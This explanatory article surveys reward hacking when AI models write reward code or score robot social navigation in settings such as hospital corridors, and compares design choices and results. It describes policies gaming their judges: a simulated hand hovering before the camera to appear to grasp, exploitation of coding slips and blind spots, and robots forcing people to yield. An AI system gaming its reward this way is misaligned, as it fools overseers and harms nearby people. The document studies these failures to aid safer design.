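# Reward hacking when vision-language models supervise robot social behaviour

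## Background: social behaviour, rewards and model judges

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises a measured reward but fails to improve, or harms, what the designers meant the reward to represent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and the familiar cases involve video games and simulated bodies. The same problem now arises with robots that work among people. Engineers increasingly use AI models to supply the reward for these robots, either by having a language model write the scoring program or by having a model that can interpret images score the robot's behaviour. Training may then raise the score while the people nearby find the robot no better than before, or worse.

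A team at University Hospital LMU Munich that included Sehn ran a delivery robot in a nuclear medicine ward for seven months, together with a phone app that let patients contact staff. A robot that carries linen and medicines along a hospital corridor has to pass nurses, patients and visitors. It is easy to check whether the linen arrived, but much harder to check whether the robot passed a patient with a walking frame in an acceptable way. Most of what follows depends on that difference.

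### Policy, reward and judge

The robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In the corridor, the observations might be a laser scan, camera images and the position of the goal, and the output a speed and a direction, updated several times a second. Reinforcement learning finds this rule by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) describes the aim of the method in the same way. The trials mostly run in simulation so that the robot's errors don't affect patients.

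In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to cross a dense crowd. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 20 for colliding with a person. At every other step, it earns 2 points for each metre it has moved closer to the goal and loses points if it stands where a prediction program expects a person to be within the next five steps. This penalty is 20 points halved once for each step into the future, so the robot loses 10 points if the person is expected on the next step, 5 if on the one after, and a little over 0.6 at five steps. A 10-point penalty cancels five metres of progress. If the robot gets in the way of several people at once, only the largest penalty counts, so squeezing between two people is penalised no more than crowding one of them.

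That formula covers only geometry, so it has no term for a muttered "excuse me" or for the pain of the person in the way. A vision-language model (VLM) looks attractive here because it takes images or video together with text and answers in text or scores. An engineer can show it a clip of the encounter and ask whether the robot gave way politely. From here on, a judge is any model whose scores or preferences reward or evaluate a robot's behaviour. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the evaluator as one of five roles for a VLM. In that role, the model scores candidate behaviours while an ordinary planner still drives the robot. A model can also supply the reward in other ways, including writing it as code, and the choice affects what can go wrong.

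A false positive is a failed or unwelcome behaviour that the judge scores as good. For example, the robot clips a drip stand while passing it, but the judge rates the movement as smooth. A blind spot is a kind of behaviour or context that the judge systematically misreads or cannot observe. If the judge receives only silent video from the robot's forward camera, it cannot observe what happens behind the robot or hear what anyone says, and these blind spots will keep causing false positives.

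### What counts as good behaviour in a corridor

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. Under this definition, the target of training is how the people present experience the robot, which no sensor on the robot records.

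Distance is the easiest part of social behaviour for engineers to specify. The usual figures are 0.45 metres for a person's intimate space and 1.2 metres for personal space. A narrow corridor can force the robot within 1.2 metres of a person, and how the encounter feels then depends on things such as who yields, how early the robot commits to a side, and whether it says "on your left". A robot with a head must also manage its gaze, and Francis and colleagues count unexpected head movements among the things that make people uncomfortable. A gesture can settle a deadlock, as when a driver waves another car through a junction. Timing matters for all of these behaviours, since a robot that stops to yield one second too late blocks the corridor instead. Some social behaviour is purely conventional, such as which side to pass on, but a robot that ignores the local habit will keep dodging to the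 same side as the person it meets.

Francis and colleagues come close to proposing that a designer simply add these things up. They list eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (others can infer what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and fitness to context. The first seven can serve as extra objectives, but the eighth sets their weights, so no fixed sum suits every context. In their hospital example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can acceptably be more brusque than one delivering mail. The two could pass the same patient at the same distance and speed, and only the mail robot would have behaved badly.

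The answer also depends on whom one asks. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot and found that units received it differently. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, reports that staff in the post-natal unit, who had fewer emergencies and less to juggle, came to see the robot as a useful colleague. Ohnishi (2024) points out that medical staff, who keep an eye on patients from a distance, also need to feel at ease with what they see the robot do around them. Tampere University observed a logistics robot at another hospital, where staff looked forward to the technology but could not always tell where the robot was about to turn.

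### Physical measures and human measures

Researchers measure a robot's social behaviour in two ways. One uses physical measures, which are calculated from recorded positions. The simplest is a count of collisions. Another is minimum distance, the smallest gap between the robot and any person during an episode. It describes a single moment, so a robot that comes within 30 centimetres of a patient for an instant gets the same figure as one that follows the patient at 30 centimetres down the whole corridor.

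The intrusion time ratio is the fraction of time a robot spends in the predicted future positions of nearby people. Liu and colleagues compute it as c/C, where C is the number of steps in the episode and c is the number in which the robot overlaps a position that some person will occupy within the next five steps. For scoring, they replaced the predictions with the true future positions, so that a poor predictor could not make the robot's behaviour look better than it was. These positions are available in a simulator, or afterwards from a recording of a real corridor. Over 500 test episodes, their best policy without access to true future positions had a ratio of about 4 per cent, compared with nearly 20 per cent for ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance rule.

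Measures such as collision counts are easy to collect and repeat, but they can mislead. Francis and colleagues report an anecdote from developers whose robots had a good collision record around the office but then collided with visitors. The development team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way, so the collision count partly reflected the team's behaviour.

Human measures ask people directly, usually by questionnaire. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) assembled the Godspeed questionnaires in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, with one short questionnaire for each concept in the title. Respondents mark a point between two opposite words, such as "anxious" and "relaxed". The Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, has people rate a robot's warmth, competence and discomfort,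 meaning how uneasy it makes them. For the corridor, perceived safety and discomfort are the obvious scales to start from, since they matter more than how lifelike the linen trolley seems. Godspeed is widely used, but the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) entry lists only a reliability measure for the original paper, with no test of whether the items group into the intended scales and no test of validity, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to.

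Many researchers nonetheless treat human ratings as the gold standard, provided that the study uses validated questions. The drawbacks are cost and variance, and raters react differently to the robot at their hundredth meeting than at their tenth.

The two families can give different results for the same encounter. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way under five different controllers. One controller signalled a passing side chosen in advance. People walked more smoothly around it, measured by average acceleration, than around a plain controller that signalled nothing, but they gave both the same RoSAS competence score, 5.05 out of 9. Ratings rose, to about 5.7, only for controllers that adapted the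 side to the person. A reward based on smooth walking would therefore have scored the fixed-side controller above the plain one, although people rated them equally competent. The researchers tuned the controllers by hand, so the study involved no training and no model judge. The participants were mostly young people from a university who knew something about robots, and hospital patients might well give lower ratings.

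### Reward hacking and what resembles it

The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let J₁ be the score the model judge gives a robot's policy, and J₂ the score the people in the corridor would give it. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises J₁ but lowers J₂.

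In their example, a cleaning robot works in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this kind of reversal cannot happen. Leaving things out of a reward is safe as long as the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing that remains. A corridor reward that scores distance but omits yielding, timing and speech probably does not meet this condition.

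Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. By this standard, every informative but imperfect judge is hackable, so calling a particular judge hackable tells us little about it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves one of its own guarantees for a set of two policies, an optimised one and a reference. That narrower comparison is closer to what a builder needs to know, which is whether a given training run, from its starting policy, raised the score and left people no better off. The damage often comes late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which both rewards rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

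Three other things can look like this in a training log. One is an intended trade-off. When Liu and colleagues gave their robot a better predictor of human movement, its average path grew from 20.1 to 21.3 metres and its crossing time from 14.0 to 15.0 seconds, while the intrusion time ratio fell from 7.0 to 4.2 per cent. Paths became longer and slower because the designers chose a reward that penalises short, impolite ones. The formula above would flag a conflict if J₂ stood for path length alone, so J₂ has to be people's overall verdict and not one component of it.

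Liu and colleagues also anticipated a reward hack in the same study. Their simulated pedestrians react to one another but never to the robot, because otherwise the robot could learn to push through and make everyone yield while still earning a high reward. In a hospital, a robot with that policy might achieve an excellent intrusion time ratio because patients had backed against the wall to avoid it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this precaution makes the simulation less realistic, since real people do react to robots.

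A judge may also be merely noisy. It might score the same pass 6 on one viewing and 8 on the next, with no pattern to the errors. Such errors largely cancel over many episodes, so they give the policy nothing consistent to exploit. When many candidate policies are compared, one can still look better than it is because of lucky scores. Scoring that policy again on fresh episodes removes this advantage, but not an advantage gained from a blind spot in the judge.

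The last problem that can be mistaken for reward hacking is an undertrained policy. The robot hesitates and blocks doorways, people dislike it, and a competent judge also scores it low. Further training should improve both the score and people's experience. Reward hacking appears as a gap between the two, so nobody can diagnose it from the reward curve alone.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known robotic case predates VLM judges and used human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training a program without a hand-written reward. The program began with random movements. From time to time, a person watched two short clips and picked the better one. The program fitted a reward function to those choices, trained its policy against that function, and selected more clips for comparison where it was least certain.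 The method generally worked well. A simulated body learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

On another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the human evaluators saw the scene from a single angle and could not judge depth, so they approved clips in which the hand had not grasped the object. The reward function was fitted to these false positives, and training then reinforced the hovering. OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth, which fixed this particular trick but left the method unchanged.

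This evidence comes from simulated manipulation, with no bystanders whose feelings could count, and it applies to the corridor only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Dharna and colleagues argue from later cases that large pretrained models have not removed such failures and can make them worse. Suppose a VLM scores the delivery robot from its forward camera, and the robot happens to swing towards the wall whenever it passes someone. The clip shows an empty wall and no conflict. White lines would not fix this, and the VLM would need footage from a second camera.

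## Choosing how the model supplies the reward

A second camera helps only a model that judges images, and a model can instead write the reward as a program without seeing any. It can also score how well an image matches a sentence, choose the better of two episodes, or rate each episode on a scale. Alternatively, it can advise a planner while the robot drives, in which case nothing is trained against it. This choice determines what information the model receives and how often the engineer has to query it, and therefore which errors a policy can exploit. Most of the training results below come from simulated bodies and robot arms with nobody nearby. Only the planner design has ratings from people who walked past the robot.

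### Reward code written by a language model

Writing a reward by hand is slow and unreliable. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were suboptimal. *Eureka* uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write rewards instead.

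GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the source code of a simulator, without any existing reward. It returned reward code as a Python function that computes a number from the simulator's variables. In one example, where a robot hand turns an object to a target angle, the function adds 0.5 times a term for the angle and 0.3 times a term that grows as the nearest fingertip approaches the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast.

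GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round. Ma and colleagues trained policies on them and scored each policy with a separate fitness function, F. They then put the best reward function back into the prompt, with a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions. With five rounds and five independent runs, one task could use up to 400 reward functions, plus a training run for each one that worked. GPT-4 is not used while a policy trains, so the training runs take nearly all the compute.

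The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the 29 simulated tasks. The benchmarks supplied F, which for the two-handed manipulation tasks recorded whether the policy had succeeded, but nobody has such a function for the comfort of a patient in a corridor. If an engineer used the intrusion time ratio as F, both the policy and the search would be optimising against stand-ins for comfort. The policy would exploit gaps in the reward code, and the search would keep whichever of the 400 functions scored best on the ratio.

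*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces F with feedback from a person. Its language model receives a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes, with helper functions and sometimes one worked example from a similar task. An interpreter runs the reward code that the model writes and returns any error messages for correction, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none. After each training cycle, a user watches a video of the policy and describes in ordinary words what is wrong with it. For instance, a simulated four-legged robot was told to lie down, but the instruction didn't specify which way up. The user specified the orientation of the torso, and the next version of the code produced the right posture. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better.

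A policy can exploit anything that the program has no variable for. Suppose the corridor simulator supplies positions and speeds, and the code penalises the robot for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone. The robot can then follow a patient at 1.25 metres for the whole length of the ward without penalty. A policy can also exploit coding mistakes. In the hand-turning function as Ma and colleagues print it, the penalty is zero up to a spin of 0.5 and exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) for any faster spin ω. The penalty peaks just past the threshold and then shrinks as the object speeds up, falling below 0.01 at a spin of 1.5, so a policy could avoid almost all of it by spinning the object much faster. Anyone who reads Python can find this mistake in the code, and none of the image-based designs below offers a comparable chance to spot errors.

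These two systems date from 2023, and later work uses the same basic loop. *EvoNav* (2026) extends it to crowd navigation with a three-stage search that starts with checks on recorded trajectories, which take little compute.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used no reward program at all. They relied on CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn text and images into vectors in the same space. Its training pulls each image towards its own caption and away from others. If l is a sentence describing the task and ψ(s) is the image of state s, the reward is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

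R(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / (‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖).

Much of an image's vector has nothing to do with the task, since it also reflects things like the floor and the lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a second sentence describing the scene in its neutral state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length one, and let L be the line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

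R_reg(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L **s** + (1 − α) **s** − **g**‖².

When α is 0, the reward is the plain cosine similarity, and when α is 1, it depends only on the image's position along the line from baseline to goal. Most values in between worked better than either extreme, perhaps because the line misses some of what matters.

CLIP encodes the sentence once, then encodes every training image in batches. This design needs more queries than any other here, but each takes little compute. With one sentence per task and the largest public CLIP model, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, stand, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, with a 100 per cent success rate on each. It put its hands on its hips 64 per cent of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. These figures are rough because one of the researchers rated the videos. In a simpler task, where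 a car had to climb a hill, training failed until the researchers added realistic textures to the scene, which had been a plain line drawing.

For the corridor, the more serious limit is that this reward is computed from one image at a time, while giving way happens over several seconds. A robot parked beside a patient may match "a robot waiting politely for a patient" very well in every frame, even if the patient is waiting for the robot to move. A policy trained on that description might learn to park next to people, and the reward, a single number, would not show why it had risen.

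Researchers soon moved on from plain similarity. *Preference VLM* (2025) calls it too coarse for fine manipulation and adds human feedback. Others query a newer VLM directly, but this does not remove the problem by itself. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from an unguided VLM rose during training while the policy never completed its task. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM said yes too readily when asked for a plain yes or no about a 16-frame video, so the paper counted an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled episodes, this stricter rule produced far fewer false positives. Such a threshold can filter out doubtful approvals, but not false positives to which the model assigns a high probability.

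### Preferences between pairs of episodes

Raw scores from a VLM tend to be noisy and inconsistent. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked for comparisons instead, much as OpenAI had done with human evaluators. At intervals during training, their program randomly selects pairs of images from the policy's recent behaviour. The VLM first describes both images and discusses how well each meets the goal. Given this discussion in a second prompt, it then labels the pair 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if it cannot tell. The program discards pairs labelled −1.

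A small reward network then learns to reproduce the labels. For two episodes a and b, the Bradley-Terry model turns the network's rewards r into a probability that a is the better one:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(Σ r(sₜᵃ)) / [exp(Σ r(sₜᵃ)) + exp(Σ r(sₜᵇ))].

Training minimises the loss

L = −E[ y log P(a ≻ b) + (1 − y) log P(b ≻ a) ],

where y is 1 if the VLM chose a and 0 if it chose b. Suppose the network gives a corridor pass a total reward of 2 and another pass a total of 1. It then puts the probability that the first is better at 0.73. If the VLM agrees, the loss is 0.31, and if the VLM disagrees, the loss is 1.31 and the network shifts its rewards accordingly. Wang and colleagues represented each episode by a single image, so each sum has only one term.

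The network supplies the policy's reward at every step, and the VLM only compares periodic batches of episode pairs. This saves VLM queries but leaves two kinds of error for the policy to exploit. The VLM may prefer the wrong episode, and the network may predict the wrong reward for behaviour that no pair has covered. New comparisons can correct the network's predictions because they come from the current policy, but they repeat the VLM's mistakes. If two corridor passes differ only in something the VLM cannot make out, such as a brush against a sleeve, the pair is labelled −1 and discarded, so the network learns nothing about that contact. Comparisons are also relative, so the VLM can prefer the least rude pass even when every pass in the batch was rude.

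A single final image is a weak basis for judging navigation, because the linen trolley looks the same at the end of the corridor however it got there. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by drawing the robot's path on the last camera image, as a line that darkens from bright yellow over time. With this line added, the VLM's preferences became about 15 to 20 per cent more accurate on simulated manipulation tasks. In a corridor, the line would show where the robot went, but people would appear only where they stood in the last frame, if they were still in view.

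Singh and colleagues also added a second term to the loss:

L_agent = λ E[−R(τ)],

where R(τ) is the learned reward of an episode τ from the current policy. They intended it to stop the reward network from favouring unsuccessful behaviour. As written, though, the network can lower this loss by raising the reward of whatever the policy already does, good or bad. If the policy has settled on a trick that the VLM doesn't recognise, this term would strengthen the trick. Their complete method still reached success rates of around 70 to 80 per cent on the manipulation tasks, compared with under 50 per cent for standard approaches, so the effect may be small when the VLM judges well. Nobody was present in those simulations, and a builder who borrowed the method for a corridor should test the term separately.

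Later work gives the VLM more information and removes the intermediate reward network. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) shows the VLM the first, middle and last frame of each segment and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences.

### Models trained on scored robot episodes

The designs described so far use general-purpose models without further training. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained VLMs specifically to score robots. The main obstacle is a shortage of examples of failure, because most public robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations.

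In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from successful demonstrations. They started with up to 1,200 demonstrations from each part of Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million real-robot episodes, and gave each the top score of 5. They then changed the instruction while keeping the video the same. A clip of a robot placing a pepper in a pot is a success for "put the pepper in the pot", a partial success for "put the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". One VLM described the video, a language model proposed the new instructions, and a VLM then rejected labels that did not fit. The researchers also cut successful videos short so that the task remained unfinished, and added episodes from RoboArena, an evaluation project in which people had scored real successes and failures.

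The scores follow a fixed scale on which 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after finding that policies in simulation learned much more slowly from a learned yes-or-no reward than from a learned progress score. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on 45,072 scored episodes. The model receives the instruction and the whole video and returns one score at the end of the episode.

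In reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, the larger version raised the success rate at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person supplied the reward. At moving a toy monkey, the success rate rose from 5 to 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with the human reward. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combined scoring with the pairwise comparisons of the previous design. Their model, also built on Qwen3-VL, learns three things at once:

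L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

The first part is a loss that trains the model to choose the better of two videos. The second trains it to estimate progress at each frame, with a target of t/T for frame t of a successful video of T frames. The third trains it to recognise when the task is complete. Failed attempts have no natural progress label, since nobody can say whether a dropped cup is 40 or 60 per cent of the way to the shelf, but comparing a failed attempt with a success requires knowing only that it failed. This let Liang and colleagues use large numbers of failures in a collection of over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot.

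They built the pairs in three ways. Some pairs set a success against a failure, or more progress against less, on the same task. Others show two different tasks and label the one that does not match the instruction as worse, with zero progress throughout. The rest take a successful video and play part of it backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. On robot scenes absent from the training data, adding comparisons to progress training raised the agreement between the model's ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts and their true order from 0.31 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Adding failures as well raised it to 0.64. Two methods that prompt an untrained VLM scored 0.13 and 0.19. On a real arm, training with this reward raised success on one task from 20 to 85 per cent in under 45 minutes.

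A model that returns a reward after every frame needs more queries than one that scores only whole episodes. Neither kind gives reasons for its scores. A model that ranks better can still be exploited. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that optimising against either model raised success but also made the robot act on the wrong object more often.

This is the strongest of the image-based designs for tasks with a visible result, but it would transfer poorly to the corridor. A top score means that the final state satisfies the instruction, so a robot told to "take the linen to room 12" could earn one even if it squeezed a patient against a handrail on the way. The videos played backwards could even do harm, because a model that has learned to treat reversing as lost progress may well mark down a delivery robot that has to reverse to let a wheelchair through. An engineer could fix this with scored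 episodes of robots among people, but neither team collected any.

### Advice inside a planner

Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, left the policy out. Their wheeled robot uses an ordinary planner that repeatedly considers possible movements and carries out the one with the lowest cost:

C = α C_goal + β C_obst + γ C_social.

The first two terms cover progress towards the goal and obstacles. The third comes from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A fast object detector watches the camera feed, and only when it finds a person, a gesture or a door does the system query GPT-4V. The prompt contains the camera image, the robot's current heading and speed, and a few rules of etiquette, such as passing on the right. GPT-4V answers in a fixed form, with a direction (left, straight or right) and a change of speed (slow down, speed up, constant or stop). The system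 converts the answer into a recommended forward speed v_h and turning speed ω_h, and charges each possible movement for its distance from them:

C_social = w_l ‖v − v_h‖ + w_a ‖ω − ω_h‖.

Nothing in this arrangement learns from the VLM, so training does not reinforce the VLM's mistakes, and each one causes a single bad pass. The planner minimises a cost that depends on the VLM, but the VLM never scores the candidate movements, so the planner cannot search for one that the VLM would overrate.

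Song and colleagues tested the robot with seven participants, who approached it head on, with and without signalling it to stop, crossed its path, and passed it at a narrow doorway. Each participant met every controller three times in each situation. On a five-point questionnaire, the VLM-guided robot averaged between 4.04 and 4.35, while the same planner without the social term averaged between 3.38 and 3.99. Only the VLM-guided robot responded to the stop signal. The gap was small at the doorway, where the plain planner often failed to find a path and froze, which looked much like waiting politely. An observer who relied on video could also mistake freezing for politeness, and a judge used for training could end up rewarding the planner's failure.

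Wrong advice is still a risk because it immediately affects how the robot moves. Song and colleagues warn that VLMs still make mistakes and that relying on them alone would be unsafe, so they make the advice only one term in the cost. But obstacle avoidance is also only a weighted term in their formula. Cai and colleagues describe a safer general form, in which the planner first rules out any path that comes too close to a person or an obstacle, then considers the VLM's advice only when choosing among the remaining paths.

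Delay is another problem, because GPT-4V took two to three seconds to answer, whereas Cai and colleagues put the usual rate for local planning at ten or more updates a second. The planner therefore reuses each answer for 20 to 30 updates, during which a person walking at an ordinary pace covers three or four metres. If the detector misses someone, the social term stays at zero. With several groups in view, "left" or "right" may be too crude to describe a good path. Reward hacking can also return if the engineer tunes the prompt or the weights until a VLM rates the results highly, or trains a faster policy on the recorded costs.

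### Social training with other signals

Some teams train robots for social behaviour without any model judge, and their rewards have gaps of their own. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, placed a VLM inside the policy, where it interprets the scene for a module that generates paths. The reward comes from rules:

R = R_social + λ_expert R_expert + λ_smooth R_smooth + λ_eff R_eff.

The main term uses a map of a simulated city, labelled with where a robot may go, and rewards the robot for keeping clear of everywhere else, such as lawns. The other three reward similarity to expert paths, smooth motion and progress to the goal. On the team's own simulated benchmark, the full system reached the goal in 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 48 per cent for the best earlier method, and its social compliance rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 36 per cent. These gains also reflect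 a training set of seven million samples, so the reward accounts for only part of them. An engineer can read this reward and check the map. But "social" here mostly means staying on permitted ground. In a hospital corridor the whole floor is permitted, and none of the four terms measures how a patient standing there feels about the robot's approach.

*SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) trained a small VLM to state the robot's next action in words, and rewarded it according to how similar this text was to a reference answer. BERT, a language encoder, turns each word or word fragment into a vector. Precision P is the average similarity of each fragment in the answer to its closest match in the reference, recall R is the same calculation in the other direction, and the reward is 2PR/(P + R). Either measure could be hacked if used alone. Kawabata and colleagues note that precision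 alone encourages short, overcautious answers and recall alone encourages padding.

Combining them does not fix the basic weakness. "Turn left slowly" and "turn right slowly" share most of their words and would probably score as close matches, although one could send the robot into a patient. The evaluation might not reveal this because it used the same similarity measure and two related ones. It covered 60 test images, and no robot moved in the experiment.

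In *HALO* (2025), Seneviratne, An and colleagues took the reward from people. Annotators looked at images from a robot's camera and answered five yes-or-no questions: whether it could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving poorly. The answers produce a ranking of possible movements around the one that a human driver had chosen. If an annotator reports danger, a safer movement takes the driver's place at the top. A network that receives the image and a movement then learns scores θ that make the observed ranking σ likely, under the Plackett-Luce model:

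P(σ) = ∏ⱼ exp(θ_σ(j)) / Σₖ≥ⱼ exp(θ_σ(k)).

With only two movements, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. Seneviratne and colleagues labelled about 107,000 frames from an existing collection of human-driven robots. The collection contained very few bad examples, so they also recorded 33,000 frames of their own, mostly of short runs that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if they had continued.

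They used the learned reward in two ways, to train a policy on recorded data and as a cost in a planner. Unlike the planner that follows GPT-4V's advice, this one uses the network to score the candidate movements themselves, so it can select a movement that the network overrates even when no policy is being trained. On a real robot in unfamiliar places, the success rate was at least a third higher than with earlier camera-based methods. However, the questions are mainly about what the robot can do, and a robot can often speed up past a patient safely when waiting would be kinder.

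### The choices side by side

An engineer can combine these designs, for example by scoring distances and collisions in readable code and using a model judge only for what code cannot express. The policy can then gain less reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The table compares each source of reward on its own.

| Source of the reward | Example | Query cost | Readability | Exposure to hacking |
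|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Ma and colleagues | Up to 400 programs per task before the final training, none during it | High: every term is visible | Slips in the code, and anything without a variable |
| Image-text similarity | Rocamonde and colleagues | One cheap encoding per image | Low: a single number | Scenes that resemble the sentence; timing is invisible |
| Preferences between pairs | Wang and colleagues | Batches of pairs at intervals | Low, though the VLM explains each comparison | The VLM's mistakes and the reward network's guesses |
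| Model trained on scored episodes | Lee and colleagues | One query per episode, or one per frame for progress scores | Low: a score without reasons | Failures that score well, and harm the instruction omits |
| Advice to a planner | Song and colleagues | Two to three seconds, only when the detector finds a person, gesture or door | High: advice in plain words | None through training; wrong or late advice acts at once |
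| Rules on a map | Guo and colleagues | No judge to query | High | Map errors, and rudeness on permitted ground |
| Similarity to a reference text | Kawabata and colleagues | One cheap text comparison per answer | Medium: a clear formula over opaque vectors | Wrong actions in nearly the right words |
| Reward learned from human answers | Seneviratne and colleagues | Human labelling once, then a small local network | Low | Movements that the network overrates in unfamiliar scenes |

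## Auditing reward code written by a language model

An engineer can inspect every term of a reward program before training starts, and *EvoNav* (May 2026) shows why that is worth doing. In this system, a language model writes rewards for a simulated robot crossing a crowd. The resulting robot reached its goal more often and collided less, but the share of time it spent in people's way nearly doubled. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and neither people nor a VLM rated the robot.

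### How the search works

The search starts from a short hand-written reward, called the seed. An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes eight variants of the seed, which then go through three stages of testing, each using more resources than the last.

Stage one involves no training. The team prepared 100 crossing scenarios with ten trajectories each, about 200 frames long. At every frame, a fixed rule ranks the ten trajectories, putting success before progress before collision. The candidate reward ranks the same ten by the reward they have accumulated. The candidate's score is the average agreement between the two rankings:

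Score₁(r) = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Fⱼ) Σ_f ρ(rank_rules, rank_r),

where M is the number of scenarios, Fⱼ is the number of frames in scenario j, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The language model receives the scores and writes the next generation by editing a good program, merging two, or starting afresh. This continues for ten generations.

The rule ignores manners and can work against them. Suppose that at some frame one robot has reached its goal, a second has pushed past a patient and is well ahead of a third that waited, and a fourth has hit someone. The rule ranks them in that order, and a reward that gives the same order scores 1. A reward that penalises crowding might rank the robot that waited above the one that pushed past. That swap lowers the correlation to 0.8, so the reward without the penalty would score higher in stage one.

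In each of stage two's 16 rounds, the system trains a small policy from scratch on each candidate for 8,000 steps, tests it on 50 episodes and passes the results to the language model, which edits the code. Stage three repeats the process for three rounds with full policies, ten million training steps and 500 test episodes each. The language model also produces the final ranking by weighing all the metrics without a fixed formula.

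### Higher success, more intrusion

The baseline is CrowdNav++, which Liu and colleagues built with a hand-designed reward. The comparison also includes Eureka, the search by Ma and colleagues, and CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues developed for robot manipulation (*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, 2024). All four used the same network and training procedure, so only the reward differed. Up to 20 people cross a square 12 metres wide. With randomisation, they differ in speed and size and may change goals on the way.

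| Setting | Reward | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Path (m) | Intrusion time ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | CrowdNav++ | 89.35 | 7.88 | 21.31 | 4.18 |
| Randomised | Eureka | 86.71 | 10.03 | 20.87 | 7.26 |
| Randomised | CARD | 91.35 | 6.12 | 20.83 | 7.20 |
| Randomised | EvoNav | 93.22 | 4.47 | 20.38 | 7.71 |
| Not randomised | CrowdNav++ | 94.03 | 4.88 | 22.51 | 3.06 |
| Not randomised | Eureka | 92.71 | 5.89 | 22.18 | 7.71 |
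| Not randomised | CARD | 94.33 | 4.71 | 22.03 | 7.47 |
| Not randomised | EvoNav | 95.61 | 4.01 | 19.98 | 8.89 |

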